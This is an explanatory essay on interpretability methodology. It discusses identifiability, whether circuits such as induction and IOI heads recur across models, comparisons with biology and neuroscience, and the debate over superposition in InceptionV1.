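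Even at the right level, the evidence may fit a whole set of explanations, which Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though a magnet reveals that only one is magnetised. If the positive reviews in a dataset are all about films and the negative ones are all about restaurants, no method can separate sentiment from topic using that data alone. Joshi and colleagues cite an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in various concepts. If its assumptions hold, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale.

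How small the set has to be depends on how the features will be used. Classification works as well with linear mixtures of the true concepts as with the concepts themselves. Steering may need only the right subspace, but editing one piece of knowledge requires separating individual features.

Transportability concerns the conditions under which a causal result carries over to a new setting. Suppose an intervention on refusal has an effect of 80 points on short requests and 20 on role-play, and 90% of the test prompts are short. The average effect is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 points. If only 30% of prompts in deployment are short, the prediction becomes

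0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38 points

This calculation is valid only if the effect within each prompt type is the same in both settings and the test included every type that occurs in deployment. It cannot predict the effect on a new kind of jailbreak. Joshi and colleagues suggest that such conditions might predict which paraphrases a model edit will affect, but they present this as a research question and have not yet shown that the theory predicts failures before they happen.

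### Whether a useful explanation has to be unique

A pragmatist would say that having rival explanations does not matter, as long as the explanation used helps people predict or control the model. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Méloux and colleagues accept that this may be a reasonable position for interpretability too. On this view, researchers can judge a method by proxy tasks and leave open which explanation is true.

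Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task means little unless it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. SAE probes are their example, because the training data did not determine which features would still work on shifted data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees with the pragmatists about what explanations are for, but adds that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce chance findings if it lacks a random baseline and a measure of uncertainty. When several explanations fit, it recommends reporting all of them.

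The reply argues convincingly that rival explanations must be ruled out, but it does not show that doing so requires a formal proof of identifiability. Such proofs rest on assumptions that are hard to check in a language model, and a well-chosen held-out test can rule out a rival without a proof. Joshi and colleagues themselves say that extensive robustness testing meets part of the need.

An explanation needs to be unique only when its rivals would lead to different decisions. For example, in the network with two copies of its input, either copy is enough to predict the output. But someone who believed that A alone produced the behaviour, and removed A to switch it off, would see no change.

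## Testing whether a mechanism recurs in other models

Researchers cannot determine whether two networks have "the same circuit" by comparing lists of components, because head numbers are arbitrary. Swapping two attention heads within a layer, along with their weights, would not change what the network computes, but the circuit would look different in a comparison by head number. Researchers who claim that a mechanism recurs therefore need to define what has to match.

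### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence, an idea adapted from neurophysiology. They are easiest to see in induction heads, which continue patterns that have already occurred in the text. If "Mary Smith" appears and "Mary" appears again later, the induction head attends to "Smith" and makes it more likely as the next token. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at "Smith" that the token before it was "Mary". The induction head uses that record to locate "Smith".

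| Correspondence | What has to match | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The components do the same job | Models of various sizes have them |
| Developmental | The components appear at similar points in training | They follow similar trajectories |
| Positional | The components are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth | They tend to have similar relative depths |
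| Relational | The components interact with others in the same way | They work with a previous-token head |
| Configurational | The components occupy a similar region of weight space | Trott cites none |

Trott thinks that probably only the functional match is strictly necessary. The other matches show how similar two circuits are in other ways, and might help predict which untested models have the circuit. Such predictions are hard to check because the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones. Developers choose what to build for commercial or research reasons, and few release several random seeds or training checkpoints.

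Induction heads are also a favourable case for testing whether a mechanism recurs, because repeating an earlier sequence is an obvious way to predict the next token and researchers can define the behaviour in terms of tokens alone. A circuit for a concept that people have defined, such as deception, has neither advantage.

### 1-back heads in 36 models

In Trott's experiment on previous-token heads, which the paper calls 1-back heads, the developmental match was close, with an onset near 1,000 training steps, and the positional match was weaker. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h is

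R_h = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token i to the token before. If the shares in a four-token sentence are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 0.6. Trott averaged the scores over sentences from ten English stories and recorded the highest-scoring head at 16 training checkpoints in each of 36 Pythia models, which had between 14 million and 410 million parameters.

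A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in these top scores. The correlation between two models' curves averaged 0.99 for models of the same size trained from different seeds and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the scores started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The heads in Pythia-14M tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed.

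The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, since any two curves that start low and end high will correlate strongly. Each early checkpoint comes at twice the step count of the one before (128, 256, 512), so they locate the onset only to within about a factor of two. Each curve follows whichever head scores highest at the time, so it would not show one head taking over from another. A high-scoring head could also have almost no effect on the output, and only an intervention would reveal this.

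Other work has found similar regularity in timing. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that heads which seem to help interpret ambiguous words emerged on similar trajectories in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) cites a companion study of three models with about a billion parameters each, in which induction and previous-token circuits formed within the first 0.3–2% of training tokens. The Pythia onset is also in this range, at about 0.7% of 300 billion tokens.

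The positions of a mechanism's heads seem to depend on the weights from which training starts. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) trained one transformer body three times, varying the embeddings, data order and tokenizer. When the body began with random weights, the three runs had no induction heads in common. When it had already learned induction heads from English text, the runs kept them, and the Jaccard similarity of their induction heads was 0.83 to 0.87. Two models with matching head positions may therefore have inherited them from a shared starting model, as two fine-tuned versions of one base model would. An inherited match is much weaker evidence of a general tendency than two independent networks learning the same mechanism.

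### Matching heads by their attention patterns

One way around arbitrary numbering is to pair each head with the most similar head in another model. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, define the stability of a head h as

S_h = average over other training runs of [max over heads j in the same layer of sim(h, j)]

where sim is the cosine similarity between two heads' attention patterns, averaged over a fixed set of prompts. They trained 50 copies of each of their smaller architectures and five of each version of GPT-2 small, changing only the random seed.

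Attention heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Deeper models diverged more. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, made the heads considerably more stable. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more to the model than others in the same layer, so a high average could hide poor agreement on some of the most important heads.

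The measure gives higher scores to layers whose heads resemble one another, because any of those heads can serve as a match. Bali and colleagues found that middle-layer heads are also the most distinct from their neighbours, so some of the dip may reflect a lack of similar heads. They also report that stability falls sharply as prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. But part of such a fall can come from how the score is calculated. If one head always attends to the first token and another always attends to the previous one, their patterns agree only at the first two positions, so their similarity is 2/5 = 0.40 on a five-token prompt and 2/50 = 0.04 on a 50-token prompt.

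### The same algorithm with different parts

Even a perfect match between heads would not be needed if the networks carried out the same algorithm in different ways. An early test of this used small networks trained on group operations. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the hours on a clock under addition, or the ways of reordering five objects. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks turn each element into a matrix, multiply the matrices and compare the product with every possible answer. On a clock with n hours, the matrices are rotations and the score for answer c to a + b is

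2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

For 7 + 8 on a 12-hour clock, the score is highest at c = 3, because 15 − 3 = 12, which is a full turn. The number k sets how far each hour rotates the hand. Both k = 1 and k = 5 give the right answer, so two networks can use the same algorithm with different values of k. For other groups, the counterparts of k are the group's "irreducible representations", the basic ways of writing its elements as matrices.

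Chughtai and colleagues examined in detail one network trained on reorderings of five objects. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and removing the rest did not increase the loss. They then found the same algorithm in two architectures trained on seven groups, with four seeds each. But across 50 seeds on the five-object task, the networks differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality (models share underlying principles) and against strong universality (models learn the same features and circuits). Someone who had studied one of these networks would know what kind of algorithm to look for in another, but would still have to check which representations it used.

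Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found something similar in language models. They studied four simple tasks, including IOI and subject–verb agreement, throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

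Individual attention heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 began acting as a name mover after about four billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another head identified the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", until late in training, when a head in the last layer began doing more of this. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable.

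To test whether the IOI algorithm also stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues worked out its steps at the end of training and measured each step at earlier checkpoints and in larger models. Their measure for a step was

share = effect of ablating the expected heads / effect of ablating all heads that could supply the same input

Suppose that cutting the S-inhibition heads' route into the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.8, and cutting the routes from all heads lowers it by 2.4. The S-inhibition heads then account for 75% of the effect. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, such shares were generally above 50% once the circuit had formed, and above 70% for the heads that directly produce the answer. These shares never changed much when individual heads changed.

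This is better evidence for a shared algorithm than timing or attention patterns, because it comes from interventions. The match is still approximate. The Pythia-160M circuit had no duplicate token heads, while the larger models' circuits did. Copy suppression heads, which lower the logits of words that have already appeared, helped with IOI in Pythia but hurt performance in GPT-2 small. The Pythia models also shared training data and setup, and even the small ones could do the tasks. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, would show different trends.

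### Evidence from larger models

The general features of a circuit may transfer between models better than its details. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two code models in two languages. Mostly the same concepts had dedicated circuits in both models, but the models processed them in different layers, and the circuits built up differently across layers. Two models are too few to show whether these differences come from architecture, data or starting weights.

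*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* found that circuits for tasks combining several operations differed between architectures at about a billion parameters. It suggests that models of the same type might still have something in common. For example, mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP blocks for each token, might all build such circuits on previous-token heads, but this hypothesis is based on one model, OLMoE. It also warns that if the differences persist above 70 billion parameters, each frontier model will need its own analysis, but it did not test models of that size.

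A more practical approach is to ask whether a small model's circuit helps to predict a larger one's. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, represent the small model's circuit as a list of importance scores, s, one for each head and MLP block. A learned matrix W converts the list into a mask for the larger model:

m = σ(sW)

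Each component of the larger model then receives m times its normal activation plus (1 − m) times its counterfactual activation. Training adjusts W so that the larger model's output stays close to normal while m stays small on average. Shao and colleagues trained W on five of the MIB tasks and tested it on the sixth. The table gives the CPR for a transfer from a Llama 3 model with one billion parameters to one with three billion. A random W scores 0.25 on every task.

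| Task | Attribution on the larger model | Transferred circuit | Transferred after scrambling s |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| MCQA | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| ARC Easy | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Scrambling the scores removes most of the gain on four tasks, so the small model's circuit contributes useful information. On ARC Easy, however, the scrambled version keeps about two thirds of the gain ((0.40 − 0.25)/(0.47 − 0.25)), so W may simply have learned which components of the larger model matter for most tasks. The transferred circuits beat direct attribution on arithmetic mainly because direct attribution hardly beat chance, so that comparison is weak evidence of successful transfer. Transfer was weaker across larger gaps in size and much weaker for Qwen models. Even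 a useful prediction of which components matter does not establish that the two models use them in the same way.

### Testing for a shared interpretation without writing it down

Tigges and colleagues could test for the IOI algorithm because somebody had already described it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that does not need a description. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can then compare samples of implementations, using an algorithm called Congruity:

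1. Make variants of each model by changing components that its behaviour on the task does not depend on. These variants should all have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Take two variants of the first model and one of the second. Measure the distance between their hidden activations by how badly the best linear map from one to the other fits, in both directions.
3. Score 1 if the first variant is at least as close to its sibling as to the variant of the other model, and 0 otherwise.
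4. Reverse the roles of the models, score again and add the two scores.
5. Repeat n times and call the total s.

The result is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, each comparison scores 1 about half the time, so s/n and congruity are both close to 1. If siblings are always closer, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

The formula can be misleading when one set of variants is much more spread out than the other. Suppose the first model's variants are nearly identical, while the second model's variants surround them at a distance and lie even further from one another. The first comparison always scores 1 and the second always scores 0, so congruity is 1 even though the sets are easy to tell apart. Reporting the two scores separately would reveal the problem.

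Sun and Toneva prove bounds that relate the distance between activations, d, to the distance between interpretations, D. They define D as the furthest that any implementation of one interpretation is from the nearest implementation of the other. Under their assumptions,

D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

D ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ)/(L + 1)

κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much implementations of the same interpretation can differ, and ω is the information about the circuit that the activations don't contain. δ₁ and δ₂ measure how far each model's activations are from a linear recoding of its output, Δ is the difference between the two models' outputs, and L limits how much a small change in the circuit can alter the activations. With invented values of 0.2 for d, 0.1 for each κ, 0.05 for each of the other errors and 1 for L, D lies between 0.025 and 0.65. The bounds show that activations carry information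 about interpretations, but the bounds can be too wide to settle a particular case.

A third result gives a lower bound on how often siblings will be closer, but it seems to need an extra condition. As stated, it implies that siblings are always closer even when the two interpretations are identical, though by symmetry they should be closer only half the time in that case. The bound follows if implementations of one interpretation differ less from each other than the two interpretations do.

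The method worked well on a task with known answers. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by using counts to find duplicates. They trained 100 transformers to implement each program, using the InterpBench method. Congruity was high between transformers that implemented the same program. It averaged 0.43 between transformers that implemented different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting transformers, so the method also detected partial similarity.

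One comparison on the indirect object identification (IOI) task covered GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using ten variants of each model and 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. This agrees with earlier findings that each family has its own version of the circuit. But models in a family also share training data and design, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. A better test would compare two models from one family that are known to solve a task differently.

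Sun and Toneva also compared tasks within GPT-2. Predicting closing brackets and end-of-sentence punctuation was more congruent with identifying parts of speech than general token prediction was, but predicting articles and prepositions was not. They had expected this, since closing a bracket depends mostly on grammar, while choosing a preposition often depends on meaning.

Congruity does not show which interpretation the models share, and the changes made in step 1 determine how detailed that interpretation is. Researchers have to choose a level of detail because, as Sun and Toneva prove, any two models with the same outputs count as equivalent if any level is allowed.

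### How tied scores can create overlap

Many studies still compare circuits by counting shared parts, and small choices in how to count can determine the result. Sheng and Fu show this in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to write the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each circuit, they ranked heads by how many information-routing connections each head had and selected the top ten.

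Many heads had equal scores. Breaking ties by the order in which the program listed the heads tended to select heads with the same numbers in both models. Breaking ties at random removed almost all of the overlap, although the circuits and scores had not changed. The table gives the Jaccard similarity of the top ten entries.

| What is compared | Examples both models solved | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
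| Heads, ties broken by list order | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Random baseline for groups of connections | 0.155 | 0.137 |

A separate analysis adapted EAP-IG to score individual weights and had no ties at the cutoff. Head overlap was 0.006, compared with 0.005 for random selection.

The two models may still prove theorems in the same way, because head numbers can differ even between models with identical mechanisms. The connection groups are more informative because they record each component's layer and type instead of its number. Their overlap was also no better than chance for this pair, although it was above the random average at other levels of sparsity on the examples that both models solved. But comparing these groups would miss an algorithm that the models carry out in different layers.

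### What a cross-model comparison has to state

Sheng and Fu recommend reporting which graph the method extracts and whether that graph treats a head's queries and keys as one node or two. They also recommend reporting the extraction rule and threshold, how the method scores components and breaks ties, the level of comparison, the random baseline and any other controls. The baseline is especially important because overlap can be high by chance. When they extracted a circuit twice from the same model, the overlap between connection groups was 0.78–0.80, only slightly above the 0.75–0.77 for random circuits of the same size.

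Researchers comparing models should also report what the models share, including any inherited weights, their training data and their stage of training. It helps to run the same comparison on two seeds of one model. If the two seeds overlap by only 0.2, an overlap of 0.2 between two architectures is not evidence that the architectures differ.

Anyone claiming that a mechanism recurs also has to specify what the models share. "Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B have the same IOI circuit" could mean several things, and the results of Tigges and colleagues support only some of them. In both models, S-inhibition heads feed name-mover heads, and interventions show that these steps account for much of the behaviour. The larger model also uses duplicate token heads, and the result would hold even if the heads were in different positions in the two models. Since both models come from one family and the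 task is simple, the result is weak evidence that a model from another developer would use the same algorithm.

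## What comparisons with biology support, and where they fail

Biologists can study the kidneys of a few rats and draw conclusions about rats in general, and often about people. Interpretability researchers sometimes cite this as a reason to expect a mechanism found in one network to recur in others. Whether it is a good reason depends on why the biologists' conclusions carry over.

### From cell theory to the biology of a language model

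Drawing largely on InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, *Zoom in* (Olah et al., 2020) claimed that neural networks contain meaningful features, that the connections between features form circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. The paper called this last claim universality.

*Zoom in* models these claims on three that the physiologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann was right that the cell is the basic unit of living things but wrong about how new cells form, which he compared to the growth of crystals. Olah et al. mention his mistake because they think a bold claim can be worth stating even if it later proves false. Universality was the most speculative of their own claims, since the evidence was a few features, such as curve detectors, that they had seen in several image networks.

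In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside*, Olah said that networks with different architectures and training data learn the same features, and even connect them with the same weights. He compared this universality to the similar anatomies that evolve in different animals.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) argues that training resembles evolution, in that simple principles produce intricate results. The paper traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, handled particular prompts. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first represented Texas and then produced Austin. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

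This version of the comparison is an argument for examining many specific mechanisms closely, as biologists do. It doesn't depend on universality, because close study would still make sense if every model had different mechanisms. Biology can therefore be a useful source of methods even if it gives no reason to expect shared mechanisms. Researchers can check a borrowed method on a network whose mechanism they know. To argue from biology that mechanisms recur, they need to show that whatever makes animals alike also operates on networks.

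### Common descent and convergence

Rats and people have similar kidneys because they inherited them from a common ancestor. Two networks trained from different random weights have no common ancestor, so most similarities between animals are a poor guide to how similar the networks will be. Convergent evolution is a better comparison, because there separate lineages evolve similar solutions to the same problem.

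Octopus and vertebrate eyes evolved separately, but both use a lens to form an image. In the vertebrate eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light receptors and leave through a blind spot, whereas in the octopus eye they run behind the receptors, so there is no blind spot. Someone who knew only the vertebrate eye could have predicted the octopus's lens but would have got the wiring wrong. Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on group operations, which shared an algorithm but differed in their representations.

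Convergence is most likely when a problem has few good solutions. Neurons in the visual cortex of cats respond to edges at particular angles, and image networks learn similar edge detectors. Cats and image networks have little else in common, so the likely cause is that edges are a useful way to describe images. This supports universality for early vision, but it is much weaker evidence about how a language model finds an indirect object, because nobody has a detailed account of the brain circuit to compare it with.

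Some researchers go further and treat circuits themselves as things that training selects. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, began with this Darwinian picture but came to think it leaves out the hardest question, how to decide where one circuit ends and another begins. A cell has a membrane, but the boundary of a circuit depends on the search method and the threshold. This makes it harder to tell whether two models have the same circuit than whether two animals have the same organ.

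### Single and double dissociation

Ablation resembles the study of lesions, one of the oldest methods in neuroscience. If damage to a brain area impairs one ability and spares another, neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation. It suggests that the area is specific to the impaired ability, but a simpler possibility is that both abilities depend on the same resource and the impaired one needs more of it.

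In a double dissociation, damage to another area has the opposite effect. The following invented accuracies show the pattern in a language model:

| Ablated components | Copying a word from the prompt | Recalling a fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| Set A | 40% | 93% |
| Set B | 92% | 45% |

Together, the results for sets A and B imply that the tasks differ in at least two ways. The result for set A alone could mean that copying needs more of a shared resource than recall does, but then any damage that disrupts recall should disrupt copying even more, and ablating set B does not. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a double dissociation of this kind in their small trained models, where ablating attention heads impaired copying and ablating MLP blocks impaired memorised answers.

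Even a double dissociation does not prove that a system has a separate module for each task. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, damaged an artificial network that mapped written words to their meanings. Damage to one set of connections impaired performance on abstract words more than on concrete ones, while severe damage to another set impaired performance on concrete words more. The intact network used both sets for every word, but abstract and concrete words relied on them to different degrees.

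Neuroscientists also warn against reverse inference, which means inferring a particular mental process from activity in a brain region. The inference is unreliable because one region can serve several functions, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists it among the problems that led neuroscience to reconsider its methods. An interpretability researcher makes the same mistake by concluding that a model is continuing a repeated pattern because a known induction head is active on a new task. The head might have another function there, and the researcher would need a new intervention to find out.

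### Lesions in a microprocessor

Neuroscientists can rarely check their conclusions, because nobody knows the right answer for a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Atari 2600 game console and early home computers, and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

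For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Just under half of the transistors were necessary for all three games, and a similar number made no difference to any. The remaining few hundred mattered for only one or two games. Transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, so it would be misleading to call one that mattered only for Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording expected that the pattern would not generalise to other games.

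Other methods also found real regularities that were easy to misread. The activity of some transistors tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, which made them look tuned to brightness, like neurons in the visual system. A method that summarises the activity of all transistors with a few patterns recovered the clock signal and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. None of the methods revealed how the processor is organised, for example that it fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers from its registers to an arithmetic unit.

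There are good objections to the comparison. The processor has little redundancy, so losing one transistor can stop it, whereas a brain loses single neurons all the time without obvious harm. The three games are also poor experimental tasks, because each uses most of what the processor can do. With programs that differed in one operation, such as addition, the same lesion method might have identified the adder. Neuroscientists also normally design experiments around a hypothesis, whereas Jonas and Kording mostly applied methods to recordings and looked at the results.

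Jonas and Kording accept that brains and processors differ in many ways, but think that a good method should at least work on the simpler system. Their study shows that a lesion can disrupt one tested task and spare the others without revealing what the damaged part does, though it doesn't show that lesions are useless. A language model resembles the processor in that researchers can record everything and repeat a run exactly, but it acquired its mechanisms through training and, as with a brain, removing one part often has little effect. Testing a fourth game would have been an easy way to check whether the Donkey Kong transistor was specific to that game, and researchers can check a circuit in the same way by testing unrelated tasks.

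### Similar behaviour from different parts

Biologists also have evidence that different arrangements of parts can produce normal behaviour. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, studied a small circuit that drives a rhythm in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs. They simulated more than 20 million three-cell versions of it, varying the properties of the cells and the strengths of the connections. About 2% produced a rhythm within the range recorded from real animals. Some of these had nearly identical activity but very different cells and connections.

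Averaging circuits that work can produce one that doesn't. Suppose a circuit works only if the product of two connection strengths is close to 4. One animal might have strengths of 1 and 4, and another 4 and 1. Their average strengths are 2.5 and 2.5, with a product of 6.25, so a circuit with those strengths would not work. Similarly, a circuit averaged over several neural networks could fail to describe any of them.

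Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and Complexity in Biological Systems*, define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or produce the same output. They distinguish it from redundancy, in which the elements are identical. Identical elements can replace each other in any context, but degenerate elements may do the same thing in one context and different things in another.

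Bayat Makou and colleagues compare the many interchangeable circuits they found for copying to degeneracy in this sense. They also compare the edges specific to one frequency band to spandrels, a term that Gould and Lewontin (1979) took from architecture for traits that are not adaptations but by-products of other traits. The second comparison is looser, since a biological spandrel is part of the animal, while these edges appear in a circuit because the search algorithm had to keep some connections and discard others.

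### Backup pathways and self-repair

Degeneracy can cause an ablation study to miss both components that contribute to an output. In the invented example below, the output needs a signal of strength 3. In one network, paths A and B always carry the signal, and a later component caps the total at 3. In the other, B is a backup that makes up any shortfall from A.

| Ablated | Both paths active: A, B and output | B as a backup: A, B and output |
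|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 0, 3 |
| A | 0, 3, 3 | 0, 3, 3 |
| B | 3, 0, 3 | 3, 0, 3 |
| A and B | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Ablating either path alone leaves the output at 3, so a researcher who removes one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. Their effect shows only when both are removed. The two networks give the same output under every ablation, so the outputs can't show which kind of redundancy is present. To find out, the researcher has to record B and see whether it changes when A is removed.

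The number of tests grows quickly as combinations get larger. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability calls the underlying problem overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient to produce the same output. It recommends more targeted interventions, since limiting the kinds of explanation researchers consider would not remove the extra causes.

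McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how language models respond to such damage by comparing a layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the answer, and the total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can react. In the network where B is a backup, path A has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 0. In the language models, later attention layers often made up part of the loss. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also contributed by lowering it less after the ablation. The models were trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so training with missing parts cannot explain the repair.

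Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of one narrow task. Self-repair was common but incomplete, and its size varied greatly between prompts. Part of it required no backup component, because a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a head can make this divisor smaller, which increases the influence of the other components' outputs.

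Suppose a head and the rest of the network each contribute 3 to the correct answer, and the divisor is 2. The logit is (3 + 3)/2 = 3. Without the head it would be 3/2 = 1.5, but if the divisor falls to 1.7, it is 3/1.7 = 1.76, so rescaling recovers about 18% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda found that this effect could restore up to about 30% of a head's direct effect. Sparse sets of neurons also contributed by no longer suppressing an answer that the ablated head had promoted.

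These results make the word "backup" somewhat misleading. A component that takes over after an ablation need not exist for that purpose, and some of the repair is a side effect of arithmetic. The repair also differs from recovery after a stroke, in which the brain can reorganise over weeks or months, because a language model's weights stay fixed and the repair happens within the same run. This makes the repair easier to study, because researchers can hold later components at their original values, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did to recover the effect of the name movers.

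A model can also reach a stored fact by several paths. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so researchers might still be able to interpret each path even though no single path is necessary.

Degenerate parts can behave differently in other contexts, so an ablation that does no harm on one set of prompts may do harm on another. Researchers who use an ablation to argue that a component is unnecessary should repeat it on held-out prompts.

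### Extrapolating from a model organism

Much of what biologists know comes from studying a few species, such as mice and fruit flies, that are convenient to keep. GPT-2 small and the Pythia models play a similar role in interpretability. Researchers chose them largely because they are small and public, so they may not be typical of other models. Trott notes that cognitive science has likewise long relied too heavily on English speakers in Western, industrialised countries.

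The philosopher Daniel Steel (2008), in *Across the Boundaries*, calls the main difficulty with extrapolation the extrapolator's circle. To apply a result from rats to people, researchers need evidence that the relevant mechanism is similar in both. But if they already know how the mechanism works in people, they don't need to study it in rats.

Steel's solution is to compare only the stages where the two mechanisms are likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly affects mice. Because the animal results conflict, they cannot show on their own which species is the better guide to people. But biologists can trace how the liver processes the toxin and examine the step that makes its harmful product safe. People resemble rats more than mice at that step, which makes the rat result more relevant. This comparison requires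 some evidence about people, but much less than a complete study would.

The same approach can work for circuits. Once researchers know the steps of the IOI mechanism in one model, they can test for those steps in another without searching for the circuit from scratch, as Tigges, Hanna and colleagues did across Pythia models. They would still need a way to detect any extra steps in the new model.

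Neurophysiologists also study varied circuits, and Trott points out that they still generalise about types of cell. They can use gene expression, as well as function and connections, to decide whether two cells are of the same type. An attention head has no equivalent marker that is independent of its function and connections, so interpretability researchers have fewer ways to detect when two heads have been wrongly classed as the same type.

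### The dispute over InceptionV1

InceptionV1 was the field's first model organism, and studying it may have misled researchers about other networks. Many of its neurons were polysemantic, meaning they responded to seemingly unrelated things. One responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with fewer neurons than concepts represents the extra concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to separate these overlapping concepts.

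In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026), Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the original InceptionV1 work, argues that the field generalised too far from that one defective network. Cammarata attributes the disorder in its late layers to an architecture that made them overflow, and to weak tools that exaggerated the problem.

The main evidence comes from a redesigned InceptionV1 with the same number of parameters and the same training data as the original. According to Cammarata, almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer are interpretable, but 99–100% of those in the redesigned network are. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars of every kind, and did not combine unrelated things.

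The essay also reinterprets the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. This circuit was the only one of its kind that the original researchers published or, by Cammarata's account, ever saw. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an interview with Cammarata in MIT Technology Review, adds a new explanation for the neuron that responded to cats and cars: it detected a V shape common to both.

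The redesign is the strongest part of this case because it holds model size and data fixed. It shows that messy late layers were not an unavoidable result of having too few neurons, but it does not show directly what the original neurons were doing. To find out, Cammarata retrained the original architecture, watched its least legible neurons develop, and concluded that they had spread into related concepts. This evidence depends more than the redesign does on one researcher's judgement of which concepts are related.

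Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways this can happen, including when features do not overlap but also do not line up with single neurons. Neuroscientists were already discussing neurons with mixed responses in the 1960s, so inferring superposition from mixed responses alone was always risky.

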